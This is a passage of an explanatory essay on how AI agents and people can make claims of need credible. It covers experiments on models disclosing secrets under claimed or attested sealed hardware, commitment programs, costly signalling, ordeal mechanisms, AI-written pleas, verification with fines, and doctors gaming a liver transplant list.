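A language model runs the same way inside sealed hardware as outside it, and its only information about where it is running comes from its input. Bottazzi and Park tested how this information changes what a model reveals. Ten models each acted as a seller's agent for ten inventions and replied to a buyer's question. The researchers told the agent that it was running either outside or inside sealed hardware. In two of the "inside" versions, the agent could also call a tool to check the attestation, and the check either passed or failed.

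The researchers ran each combination five times, which gave 2,000 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| Information given to the agent | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sealed hardware | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.294 |
| Inside, no check available | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.569 |
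| Inside, check passed | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Inside, check failed | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.010 |

When the check failed, all ten models disclosed less than when they had only the assurance, and on average less than when they were told that they were outside sealed hardware, so they do recognise a warning. They were much worse at recognising safety. An assurance that anyone could have typed raised the average score by 0.142, and a passed check added only 0.023. Seven models disclosed more after the check passed, but three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.531. A sensible agent would give little weight to the assurance and a lot to the check.

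However, the models that stayed wary were right to distrust a "pass", because none of them was in sealed hardware and the tool simulated its result. A low score doesn't necessarily mean distrust either, since a seller's agent may hold back details to bargain with them. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in confidence formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that couldn't. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models did not recognise the protection, so they ran this test.

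One way around the problem is to let ordinary software make the decision instead of the model. The software can check a signature, compare two fingerprints, and hold back the principal's documents until both checks pass. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a layer of protection around AI agents that keeps tagged data private even when the model makes a mistake. At the strictest level, the agents compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The guarantee still depends on someone tagging the right data, and it would not protect a hardship that an agent mentions in an untagged message.

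### Disclosure to a counterpart that cannot exploit it

The tenant who must move by Friday would be safer if the landlord's agent could not use the deadline against them. In other cases, both sides would gain from such a restriction.

Suppose a tenant has a hospital letter showing she will need treatment nearby for a year. The landlord would save about €80 a month by not looking for another tenant. But the letter also shows that she can't live anywhere else, so the landlord could charge her €1,200 a month instead of the usual €1,000. She therefore keeps the letter private and pays €1,000. If the landlord could commit to charging €960 to anyone with such a letter, she would show it, and each would be about €40 a month better off.

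*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models agents with private information that they can prove or withhold but not falsify. Instead of acting directly, each agent submits a program, which nobody can change afterward. The program decides which other agents to disclose the information to and what action to take, and it can base these decisions on the other agents' programs.

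A program that supports a particular agreement discloses its player's information and carries out the agreed action if all the other programs are the agreed ones. If one player has submitted a different program, it discloses nothing to that player and joins the others in the response that leaves that player worst off. The tenant's program would release the letter to a landlord whose program charges €960, but withhold it from one whose program could raise the rent.

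DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs able to make conditional commitments and prove private information can support any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to leave it as badly off as possible. This includes the efficient outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, programs could make conditional commitments but not prove private information, so an agreement also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie about their circumstances. Because of that restriction, a buyer and seller who can only state their private limits will, under general conditions, miss some worthwhile deals, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983.

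Unraveling also leads people to disclose, but only because others hold silence against them. This pressure can fail when the evidence they would disclose also exposes a weakness, as DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate with two countries on the verge of war. The first offers to divide a disputed territory but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country would reject, so they fight if the second is strong.

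The second country could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. A strong second country therefore refuses the inspection and fights. Conditional programs solve this by letting the second country admit inspectors only if the first country's program rules out a sneak attack.

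Two programs that each wait for the other to cooperate could go on checking each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a program that simulates its counterpart but, with a small probability ε, discloses and cooperates without checking. The programs share a source of randomness, so copies stop checking at the same point. A player who cheats can exploit this slightly, and gains at most

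u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

where u is the highest payoff anyone can get. If u is 100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2. In return, the program can cooperate with programs written differently from itself, while the simpler version accepts only the exact programs it expects.

The assumptions are demanding, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet them. A player has to show that the code it shares controls its behaviour, and that code may contain the private information the player wanted to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only the resulting decisions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. Language models are also difficult to check, because any commitment they have is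 hard to find among billions of numerical settings. Independently trained agents may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would not determine which agreement the agents reach. A rent of €999 for the tenant with the letter also leaves both sides better off than before, but nearly all the gain goes to the landlord. The agents would still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

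A landlord could make a simpler commitment with existing tools by running a short pricing program in sealed hardware and using attestation to prove which program set the rent. The tenant's agent would need to understand only the pricing program, not the landlord's language model. How much this reassures the tenant depends on what the proof covers.

### Proof of the fact in dispute

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models two agents that estimate an item's value from different information. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value, as the seller estimates it. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ of the value, as the buyer estimates it. If the two estimates are mˢ and mᴮ, they can trade only if

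(1 − η) × mˢ ≤ (1 − σ) × mᴮ

Suppose both shares are 20%, and the seller estimates the item's value at €100 while the buyer estimates it at €80. The seller asks for €80, but the buyer will pay at most €64. If the seller proves that it followed its rule, they still don't trade, because the buyer never disputed that. Proof of the information behind the seller's estimate could help. If it persuades the buyer that the item is worth €100, the buyer will pay up to €80 and they can trade.

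Proof of an item's value can therefore justify a high price, while proof of the pricing rule can rule out a price that exploits the buyer. Neither is worth paying for unless it might change a decision. Suppose a buyer thinks an item is equally likely to be worth €60 or €100, wants no guaranteed share, and sees a price of €70. Without proof, the buyer accepts and gains €10 on average. With proof of the true value, the buyer would accept only if the item were worth €100 and would gain €15 on average, so the proof is worth €5. At a price of €50, the buyer would accept either way, so the proof would be worth nothing.

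A listener who doubts a claim of need should first identify which fact it doubts. A landlord who doubts that a tenant must move by Friday learns little from a flawless proof of low income. Xie distinguishes proof of what a principal authorised, proof of which data went in, and proof that the agreed code produced the offer. If a claim depends on all three, their coverage multiplies, so three proofs that each cover 90% together cover about 73%. A tenant should also identify which fact it doubts when a landlord promises not to exploit the deadline. The landlord could prove that its pricing code never reads the tenant's moving date, but the code might still read a "tenant score" calculated from that date.

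Sellers won't always provide the right amount of proof. They may provide too little because they don't benefit from the time and money that buyers save on checks. They may also provide too much when proof helps them charge more.

When the proof covers the dispute, both sides can be less guarded. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a seller that can't prove its restraint prices flexibly, and the buyer responds by insisting on 25% of the value. With proof, the seller restrains its pricing and the buyer asks for only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. Similarly, a tenant could let an agent discuss a deadline only with a landlord whose pricing rule the agent can check.

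## Signals of need that cost something to send

A claimant with no tax record or hospital letter to prove its need can still support its claim by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile for anyone with less need, such as standing in line for three hours. Economists call this a costly signal and usually trace the idea to Michael Spence's 1973 work on education. Spence argued that a degree can persuade employers that a graduate is able even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find studying so hard that the higher wage wouldn't make it worthwhile.

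Spence's condition is that a signal must be worth sending for people with greater need but not for people with less. Suppose the institute offers extra computing time to any scientist who fills in a form by hand. One scientist, whose project would stall without the computing time, would give up as much as eight hours of free time to get it. Another, who would merely like some to spare, would give up two. If the form takes four hours, only the first scientist fills it in. If it takes one hour, both do, and if it takes ten, neither does, so in those cases the institute can't tell from the form who has the greater need.

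The two scientists face the same cost but gain different amounts. In Spence's example, everyone gains the same wage, but studying costs some people more than others. Either difference can make a signal useful for telling people apart. Like documentary proof, though, a signal fails people whose need makes it harder to provide, such as someone too ill to fill in a long form.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

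In 1991 the biologist John Maynard Smith published a small model of a claimant and a listener who care about each other. He named it after the poet Sir Philip Sidney, who, fatally wounded, is said to have given his water to another man with the words "thy necessity is yet greater than mine". *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses a version in which gains and losses add up.

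A donor can give a recipient something, such as food. Only the recipient knows whether it is needy or healthy. On a scale where 1 is the best possible condition, a needy recipient loses 0.8 without the food, a healthy one loses 0.4, and the donor loses 0.3 by giving it away. Because the two are relatives, each also counts the other's gains and losses at half their value.

Helping a needy recipient is therefore worth ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 to the donor, which is more than the 0.3 it costs. Helping a healthy one is worth only 0.2. The donor wants to help the needy and nobody else, but a healthy recipient would still like the food. It would gain 0.4 and count half the donor's loss against that, which leaves 0.25. If a signal of need were free, every recipient would send it. To put off the healthy ones, it must cost at least

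0.4 − ½ × 0.3 = 0.25

A needy recipient gains 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 from the food, so it will signal at any cost up to that amount. If the cost is between 0.25 and 0.65, there is an honest equilibrium, in which only needy recipients signal and the donor helps all of them.

### Agents that weigh each other's interests

The minimum cost depends on k, the weight the donor and recipient give to each other's welfare. A recipient that cares more about the donor's loss gains less from lying. The table gives the minimum cost for the example above and for one in which a healthy recipient loses only 0.2 without help.

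| Weight on the other's welfare (k) | Healthy recipient loses 0.4 | Healthy recipient loses 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 | No signal needed | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the cost reaches zero when k is two thirds. A healthy recipient gains less from the food than the donor loses by giving it, and a recipient that cares this much about the donor would rather the donor kept it. A free claim of need is then honest. Cells in a single body are the extreme case, and *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) says there is no mystery about why they can signal to one another reliably.

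In the middle column, even a healthy recipient gains more from the food than the donor loses by giving it. Once k reaches 0.75, the donor prefers to help every recipient, needy or not. If k is below 0.375, the donor won't help even a recipient it knows to be needy, so signals are useless. A landlord's agent that cares only about the landlord's income is in that position.

Developers could therefore reduce the signal cost needed to make claims of need credible by building agents that give some weight to the other side's interests. The listener's weight determines whether it helps, and the claimant's determines whether it lies, a distinction that is easy to miss when relatives share the same weight. If a generous listener faces an agent that is loyal only to its own principal, the signal has to cost 0.4 instead of 0.25. Because an agent's claim to care about the listener's costs is itself cheap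 talk, the listener also needs some other way to find out how much that agent cares.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had simple programs learn the game by trial and error, and each program's reward included a share of the other's. For most settings of the game, the programs learned to give without any signal, though fewer did near the limits of those settings. This is encouraging for agents that care about each other, but the recipients in these runs were either always or never in need, so a signal would have carried no information for the donor. The programs were also far simpler than language models.

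### Begging chicks

Charles Godfray, another biologist, applied similar reasoning to chicks in 1991. In his model, a hungrier chick begs harder because it gains more from an extra mouthful, while a well-fed chick gains too little to justify the extra effort. Parents can then feed each chick according to how hard it begs.

Real chicks beg more when they have gone longer without food, and parents respond by bringing more. Starling chicks kept begging at the same level when experimenters changed how hungry their nest mates were, which suggests that their begging reflected their own hunger. The inside of a canary chick's mouth turns a deeper colour as the chick gets hungrier. When researchers reddened one chick's mouth with food colouring, its parents gave it more food. But begging doesn't always depend on hunger alone. When researchers put a chick of a larger species into a nest, the smaller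 chicks changed how intensely and how often they called, and got as much food as chicks in undisturbed nests.

The evidence that cost keeps begging honest is weaker. Begging tree swallow chicks use only about 1.3 times as much energy as resting ones. Noise can attract predators, which destroyed artificial nests that played recorded begging calls sooner than quiet nests nearby. Still, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) concludes that begging calls are far less costly than biologists have often assumed.

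The swallows, however, begged only as hard as they chose to, so their energy use shows how much energy ordinary begging takes, not how much exaggerated begging would take. Rebecca Kilner's experiments with canaries come closer to testing exaggeration. Chicks that had to beg excessively grew more slowly, both immediately and over the longer term. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they were not.

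### When honesty costs too much

Even where a costly signal works, everyone may be better off without it. Suppose six out of ten recipients in the original example are needy. A donor that can't tell which ones prefers to help every recipient, because the average recipient loses 0.64 without help, and half of that is more than the 0.3 the donor loses each time it helps. The recipients then lose nothing.

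When a recipient loses 0.25 by signaling, the donor helps only the needy and its average loss falls to 0.18. But the needy now bear the loss from signaling and the healthy go without food, so the average recipient loses 0.31. The table adds half of the other side's loss to each side's own.

| Average loss, including half of the other's | No signal | Honest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 0.30 | 0.335 |
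| Recipient | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Both sides do worse with honest signals. But if only two in ten recipients are needy, a donor without information helps nobody, so the signal cuts the recipient's loss from 0.48 to 0.40. The donor's loss still rises slightly, from 0.240 to 0.245, because the donor also cares about what needy recipients lose by signalling. A donor with plenty to share may therefore do better to help everyone who asks than to require proof of need.

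A signal can still be useful when its cost is too low to keep every sender honest. Elliott Wagner, and later Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger (2013), showed that many signalling games also have a partly honest equilibrium. Suppose 20 out of 100 recipients are needy and the signal costs only 0.1. If the donor helped everyone who signalled, all the healthy recipients would signal too, and the donor would stop helping. In the partly honest equilibrium, all 20 needy recipients and 20 of the 80 healthy ones signal, and the donor helps 40% of those who signal.

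Neither side gains by changing its strategy. A healthy recipient that signals has a 40% chance of gaining 0.25, so its expected gain of 0.1 equals the cost of the signal. Half of the recipients that signal are needy, so helping one gives the donor an expected ½ × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals the cost of helping. The signal raises the chance that a claimant is needy from 20% to 50% and costs less than half of what full honesty would require. But most needy recipients get no help, and the donor gains nothing from the information because helping and refusing give it the same expected payoff.

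Kane and Zollman simulated how often populations reach each outcome. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which full honesty was possible, started each from 1,000 random mixes of strategies, and let successful strategies spread. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting points led to honest signalling. In games where signals reduced the sender's payoff less, populations reached the partly honest outcome much more often, even when senders could choose between a signal with a small penalty and one with a large penalty. A listener should therefore expect some false claims among the true ones even after a signal is in common use.

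### Signals that cost only liars anything

The calculation above only requires that a healthy recipient lose by signalling, no matter what a needy one loses. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2001 that sending an honest signal can involve little or no loss if sending it falsely involves a large one. For a long time, many biologists had believed that honest signals had to be wasteful, an idea that Amotz Zahavi called the handicap principle.

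Suppose a landlord gives priority to tenants who must move by Friday, and requires them to start their lease that day. A tenant who really must move by then loses nothing by accepting that date. A tenant whose current lease runs for another three weeks would pay about €700 in overlapping rent, at €1,000 a month. So the landlord doesn't need to charge a fee for claiming urgency. Penalties for proven lies work the same way, since honest claimants never pay them.

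Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea with 196 students in Budapest. Senders were of two types, and both earned 1,200 forints if a receiver gave them a resource. The receiver earned the same amount for giving it to the right type or refusing it to the wrong one. Senders first chose between a weak and a strong signal, and the researchers varied how much extra the strong one cost each type.

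| Extra cost of the strong signal, in forints | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 1,500 for both types | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| 1,500 for the wrong type, 200 for the right type | 71.0% | 58.1% |

The last row is the only one in which lying cost more than the 1,200 forints it could earn while honesty still paid. The researchers separately varied whether the right type paid 100 forints for the strong signal, sent it for free or received 100 forints for sending it. Honesty was between 57% and 60% in all three cases, and the differences were not statistically significant. So people can profit from an honest signal without making it less believable.

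Receivers were still wrong about 42% of the time under the best conditions. The students had to learn an abstract symbol's meaning over the course of 20 rounds, which is harder than understanding a plea in plain words. The types also differed in how much a signal cost them, not in how much they needed the resource, so the experiment supports the general condition but is weaker evidence about need in particular.

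### Queues, forms and fees

Charging a fee is the easiest way to make a claim costly, but it is often the worst way for claims of need. Weitzman's formula for the demand for a scarce good implies that what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need. Suppose help is worth 80 points of welfare to a poor person in great need and 40 to a comfortable one. If an extra euro is worth 2 points to the poor person and half a point to the comfortable one, the poor person will pay up to €40 and the comfortable one up to €80. Both would pay a fee of €30, but only the comfortable person would pay €60, and there is no fee that only the poor person would pay. The same problem would affect a marketplace that charged AI agents a small amount to mark a request as urgent.

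Rich people can pay a fee more easily than they can spare time, so governments and charities often make people queue or fill in forms. Economists call these tests ordeals. Suppose an hour in line costs a poor person €12 in lost wages and a comfortable person €40. That hour lowers the poor person's welfare by 24 points and the comfortable person's by 20. The help is worth 80 points to the poor person, who will wait up to three hours and 20 minutes for it. The comfortable person will wait only two hours. If the wait is two and a half hours, only the poor person will accept it, even though each hour hurts that person more. But the wait uses up 60 of the 80 points, and nobody benefits from the lost hours, whereas someone would receive the money from a fee.

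The queue would select the wrong person if the numbers were different, so we need experiments to find out whether ordeals work. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2016) reports one across 400 villages in Indonesia, run as part of a government programme that gives cash to poor families. In some villages, officials visited households and automatically enrolled those who passed a test based on their assets. In others, officials gave the same test only to people who applied. Recipients were much poorer in the villages where people had to apply.

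The blog Roving Bandit (2012) gives figures from an early draft. Recipients in villages where households had to apply consumed 13% less per person than those elsewhere. The very poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits there as in the other villages, even though one might expect travelling to an office to be hardest on them.

Making it even harder to apply did not help further. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* (2013), an earlier version of the study, found that a bigger ordeal put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. It estimated that waiting times would have to rise sharply, for example by tripling to nine hours or more, to produce any detectable additional selection. The asset test probably explains why a small ordeal was enough. A well-off family that expected to fail the test would have wasted even a short trip, while a poor family had a good chance of being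 paid for it. Without the test, the same trip might have screened out far fewer people.

An AI agent can wait nine hours in an online queue, or fill in a 40-page form, while its principal is asleep. The ordeal is then almost no burden to the principal, whether the need is great or small. Every principal with an agent can pass it, so it mostly screens out people without an agent.

### When AI writes the plea

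Written appeals used to take some effort, because a person had to write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to a similar signal, the written job proposal, when AI took over the writing. The study covered about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers sent 2.7 million applications for these jobs, each with a price and a short proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job.

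Before ChatGPT, employers paid close attention to how well a proposal was tailored to the job. Improving the tailoring by one standard deviation, a common unit for the spread of scores, raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was about $150. Workers took an average of only one and a half minutes to read the job post and write the proposal. Yet those who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert conclude that the proposals worked as Spence's theory describes, because workers who were better suited to a job found the effort more worthwhile.

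In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. The average score was 5.2 before ChatGPT and 11.9 for proposals written with the button. Among the latter, proposals that workers spent longer on scored lower. By spring 2024 employers valued a better-tailored proposal only as much as a $15 price cut. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

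Galdin and Silbert then used data from before ChatGPT to simulate the same market with no written signals at all. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The strongest workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers had little except price to judge them by. Employers were slightly better off, because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers.

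Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when two of the platform's job categories got the same button. The link between tailoring and whether an employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, so workers who still wrote their own lost much of the benefit of doing so. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores based on past work, whose link with being contacted grew by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the following months, so the simulation's 5% fall in wages may overstate what happened in practice, at least in the short run.

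These workers were signalling ability, while someone pleading for help signals need. Losing effort as a signal should matter in much the same way, because a long personal letter is evidence of need only if people with little need wouldn't bother to write one. Loan requests are a closer comparison, since borrowers often explain their circumstances. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, had ChatGPT rewrite old requests from the lending site Prosper and gave them to models trained to imitate its lenders. When the simulated lenders didn't adapt, the rate at which they funded loans that would go bad more than doubled, rising by 8.3 percentage points, and their return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. When they adapted, partly by relying more on hard facts such as credit records, their return recovered to 20.6%.

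The old signal, a good letter, was also flawed, because writing one is easier for someone with more schooling, more free time or better English, none of which is a sign of need. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied 1.13 million of Americans' complaints about financial firms. The share that AI had probably written or helped write rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% of complaints in March 2024. Among complaints made after ChatGPT's release, firms granted some form of relief in 49.3% of those that AI had probably helped write, compared with 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves.

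People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also estimated its effect from local differences in internet access and in the share of residents who speak another language at home. This method gave a gain of 6.9 percentage points. It assumes that the two factors affect relief only through AI use, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT. In three further experiments, with 1,010 participants, AI editing of complaints made people more willing to grant relief even though the facts stayed the same.

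Shin and colleagues also found signs that people who turned to AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. AI use initially spread fastest where many residents spoke a language other than English at home. For these people, AI removed a barrier that had little to do with the merits of their case. The gain may shrink as more people use AI, because firms have less reason to favor polished complaints when every complaint is polished. Complaints also concern what a firm did wrong, not how badly the customer needs the money.

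AI-written pleas therefore deprive a listener of useful information if the effort of writing a plea used to reveal mostly need, but they may improve the listener's decisions if it mostly revealed education. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) similarly shows, in a model of hiring and start-up pitches, that applicants' use of AI can either increase or reduce the mistakes of the people judging them.

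An AI agent can write a long, polished and warm plea with almost no effort, so a listening agent should give those qualities no weight. Asking for the facts in a fixed form makes this easier. A listener that still wants effort to count has to ask for something the agent can't easily supply, such as one of a limited number of urgent requests or an in-person visit from its principal. The visit would have the usual problem with ordeals, since it is hardest for people who are ill or can't take time off work.

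## Checking claims and punishing false ones

An in-person visit burdens honest claimants as much as dishonest ones. A listener can spare most claimants this burden by accepting claims without proof, checking some of them, and punishing anyone whose claim turns out to be false. Economists call this costly verification because every check takes time or money.

Suppose an honest claimant receives help worth u. A lie would add g, but a liar who fails a check receives nothing and pays a fine of P. The fine can include anything the liar loses later, such as future trade with the listener. If the listener checks a share q of claims and every check reveals the truth, lying doesn't pay when

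(1 − q)(u + g) − qP ≤ u

which rearranges to

q ≥ g/(u + g + P)

In the computing example, a scientist who needs 20 hours might claim 60. If every hour is worth the same to the scientist, u is 20 and g is 40. Without a fine, the institute has to check at least 67% of claims. If it also takes 40 hours out of a liar's future allowance, checking 40% is enough. A fine of 340 hours would reduce this to 10%, but a scientist whose project ends next month would not have that many future hours to lose.

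People with little or no need are the hardest to deter, because they lose little if the listener turns them away. A scientist who needs no hours has a u of zero. With the 40-hour fine, the institute must check 60% of 60-hour claims to deter this scientist, but only 20% of 10-hour claims. A listener should therefore check large claims more often than small ones.

The rule also assumes that a scientist caught lying gets nothing. If the institute still gives an exaggerating scientist the 20 hours the work needs, only the fine deters lying, and the share of claims it must check becomes g/(g + P). That share is 50% with the 40-hour fine and 100% without one, because a claimant whose false claim is only corrected loses nothing by trying it.

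Another weakness of checks is that they seem pointless when they work. If every claimant is honest, the listener never catches anyone and can save money by stopping. But claimants who expect it to stop will start lying, so the listener must commit to keep checking. An AI agent could do this by letting attested software choose at random which claims to check.

### Deciding whom to check

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out whom to check when several claimants want one indivisible good and the listener can't fine or charge them. Suppose an institute can lend a machine to one of two scientists, Ada and Carl, for a week. The benefit of lending it to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points, and only that scientist knows the figure. Each check subtracts 8 points from the benefit and always reveals the truth.

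Without checks, both scientists claim 100, and the institute gets a benefit of 50 on average. If it always checks the higher claim and lends the machine only if the claim is true, both scientists are honest. The institute then gets the higher of the two benefits, which averages 67, or 59 after the cost of the check.

The institute can do even better by not checking when there is little to gain. It names one scientist, say Ada, as the favoured claimant. If Carl claims 40 or less, Ada gets the machine and the institute checks nobody. If Carl claims more than 40, the institute checks whichever scientist made the higher claim. That scientist gets the machine if the claim is true, and otherwise the other one gets it.

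Neither scientist can gain by lying. Carl can win only if his claim is above 40 and higher than Ada's, and the institute checks every such claim. If Carl claims 40 or less, Ada gets the machine whatever she says, but if he claims more, she can win only by passing a check. The institute now gets 61 points on average after costs and makes a check in 60% of weeks.

The threshold of 40 comes from comparing the institute's two options once it has heard Carl's claim, b. Lending the machine to Ada unchecked brings 50 on average. Checking the higher claim brings 50 + b²/200 on average, minus the 8 points for the check. The two options are equal when b²/200 = 8, so b = 40.

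Somebody has to get the machine when all the claims are low. The institute always chooses the same person then, which also lets it skip the check whenever that person is the only one with a high claim. This occasionally gives the machine to the wrong person: in 8% of weeks, Ada gets it even though Carl's benefit, while below 40, is higher than hers.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the favoured claimant should be someone whose claims are expensive to check, whose need is probably high, or whose need is fairly predictable. If a check on Ada cost 18 points and one on Carl still cost 8, the institute should favour Ada and check only when Carl claimed more than 50. This rule gives people who lack documents some benefit of the doubt, but it may not help them much. In one of the economists' examples, the favoured claimant is too expensive to check, while the rival costs almost nothing to check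 and nearly always clears the threshold. The favoured claimant therefore gets the good just over 1% of the time, even though it may well be more deserving.

The threshold also requires the listener to know how needs vary. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) studies a more cautious listener that wants a rule it can rely on whatever the claimants know about their own cases. Its best rule is to give the good to the claimant with the highest expected value, regardless of what anyone claims.

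### Fines that take back only part of the gain

Listeners often learn the truth only after they have helped, when it is too late to take everything back. For example, a grant agency might bar a dishonest winner from future grants but fail to recover the money in court. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a listener that always discovers a winner's lie but can destroy only part of the winner's gain.

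Suppose the institute can punish a false claim by destroying 60% of the machine's value. If the machine goes to whoever claims the greatest need, a scientist with a low need has almost no chance of winning honestly. Claiming 100 gives that scientist a real chance of winning, and the penalty still leaves 40% of the value. Scientists with greater needs then have to exaggerate too, until everyone claims 100 and the institute is in effect running a lottery.

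To keep people with low needs honest, the institute has to give a low claim at least 40% of a high claim's chance of winning. When there are many claimants, the best way to do this is a shortlist. Suppose 100 scientists have needs spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours. The best cutoff is about 61 hours. The institute shortlists all 39 scientists who claim more than that and a random 40% of the other 61, then draws the winner from these roughly 63 names.

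A scientist below the bar who lies is certain to reach the shortlist, instead of having a 40% chance, but would keep only 40% of the prize. These effects cancel out, so lying gains nothing. The winner needs 61 hours on average, compared with 50 in a plain lottery. Once there are enough applicants, adding more doesn't improve the result. With only a few claimants, the best rule gives the prize to the highest claim, but treats all claims above a certain level as equal to each other, and likewise all claims below a second, lower level.

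Lotteries can also help when the listener never discovers the truth but lying takes effort. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study claimants who can inflate the evidence of their merit, with larger exaggerations taking more effort. Suppose each hour that scientists add to their true need takes effort worth 5% of an award, and everyone who claims at least 60 hours gets an award. A scientist who needs 55 hours will then add five, because the effort is worth only 25% of the award.

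Now suppose the chance of an award rises steadily from zero for a claim of 50 hours to 100% for a claim of 70. Each extra hour claimed adds 5 percentage points to the chance but takes effort worth 5% of the award, so exaggerating gains nothing. If needs are spread evenly, the institute gives out as many awards as it would with a cut-off at 60 hours and honest claims. Some awards go to scientists who need 55 hours instead of scientists who need 65, but nobody wastes effort padding a claim.

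Li and Qiu prove that when many claimants compete for a large number of awards, the best rule includes a lottery of this kind for claims near the cut-off. That rule may still leave some exaggeration just above the lottery's range. The result assumes that the listener cares about both the effort claimants waste and who gets the awards. Their model has no checks or fines, but an expected fine that rose by a fixed amount for each exaggerated hour would have the same effect on a claimant's choice.

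### Doctors and the liver waiting list

About 6,000 people a year received a new liver in the United States, and more than 2,000 died waiting for one. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of those who were not, however ill they actually were. Doctors at each transplant centre reported their patients' condition, much as an AI agent states its principal's need, so this sharp cut-off gave them a strong reason to exaggerate how ill their patients were.

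*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) quotes reports that patients the University of Illinois listed as in intensive care spent weekends at home. One performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the government insurer, fined the university $2 million. The blog post *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market (by Jason Snyder)* (2009) recalls that surgeons used to doubt that incentives mattered in their field, since "no one chooses to become sick". It became easier to explain that incentives matter after a 2003 settlement over hospitals that had made patients look sicker than they were.

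In March 2002, the United States removed intensive care from the criteria and began ranking patients by clinical measurements alone. Snyder compared transplants before and after the change. The number of patients in intensive care when they received their transplant fell abruptly, though the average patient was, if anything, slightly sicker than before. If intensive care had reflected only medical need, its use should not have fallen.

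The fall was steepest in areas where several centres competed for the same livers. The share of relatively healthy patients in intensive care also fell most in those areas. A centre with no local rival was mostly ranking its own patients against one another, so it had less to gain by making them all look worse. Snyder mentions a similar pattern in heart transplants. Areas with more centres listed more of their patients as most urgent, but the difference disappeared once stricter rules took effect in 1999.

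Snyder found no evidence that the exaggeration had sent livers to the wrong people. Each competing centre seems to have moved its own sickest patients up the list, so the false claims largely cancelled out. But the centres still filled intensive-care beds with people who did not need them. A centre that stopped exaggerating while the others continued would only have put its own patients at a disadvantage.

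The new American score, called MELD, uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within three months. According to *In the Literature* (2016), doctors lost most of their ability to exaggerate because others could verify the laboratory values. Germany adopted the score in 2006, but some doctors there falsified it. After irregularities emerged in 2012, outside specialists reviewed all 46 German liver transplant centres and found serious violations at four. Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021) report in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver...* that staff had manipulated blood samples and recorded dialysis that never took place.

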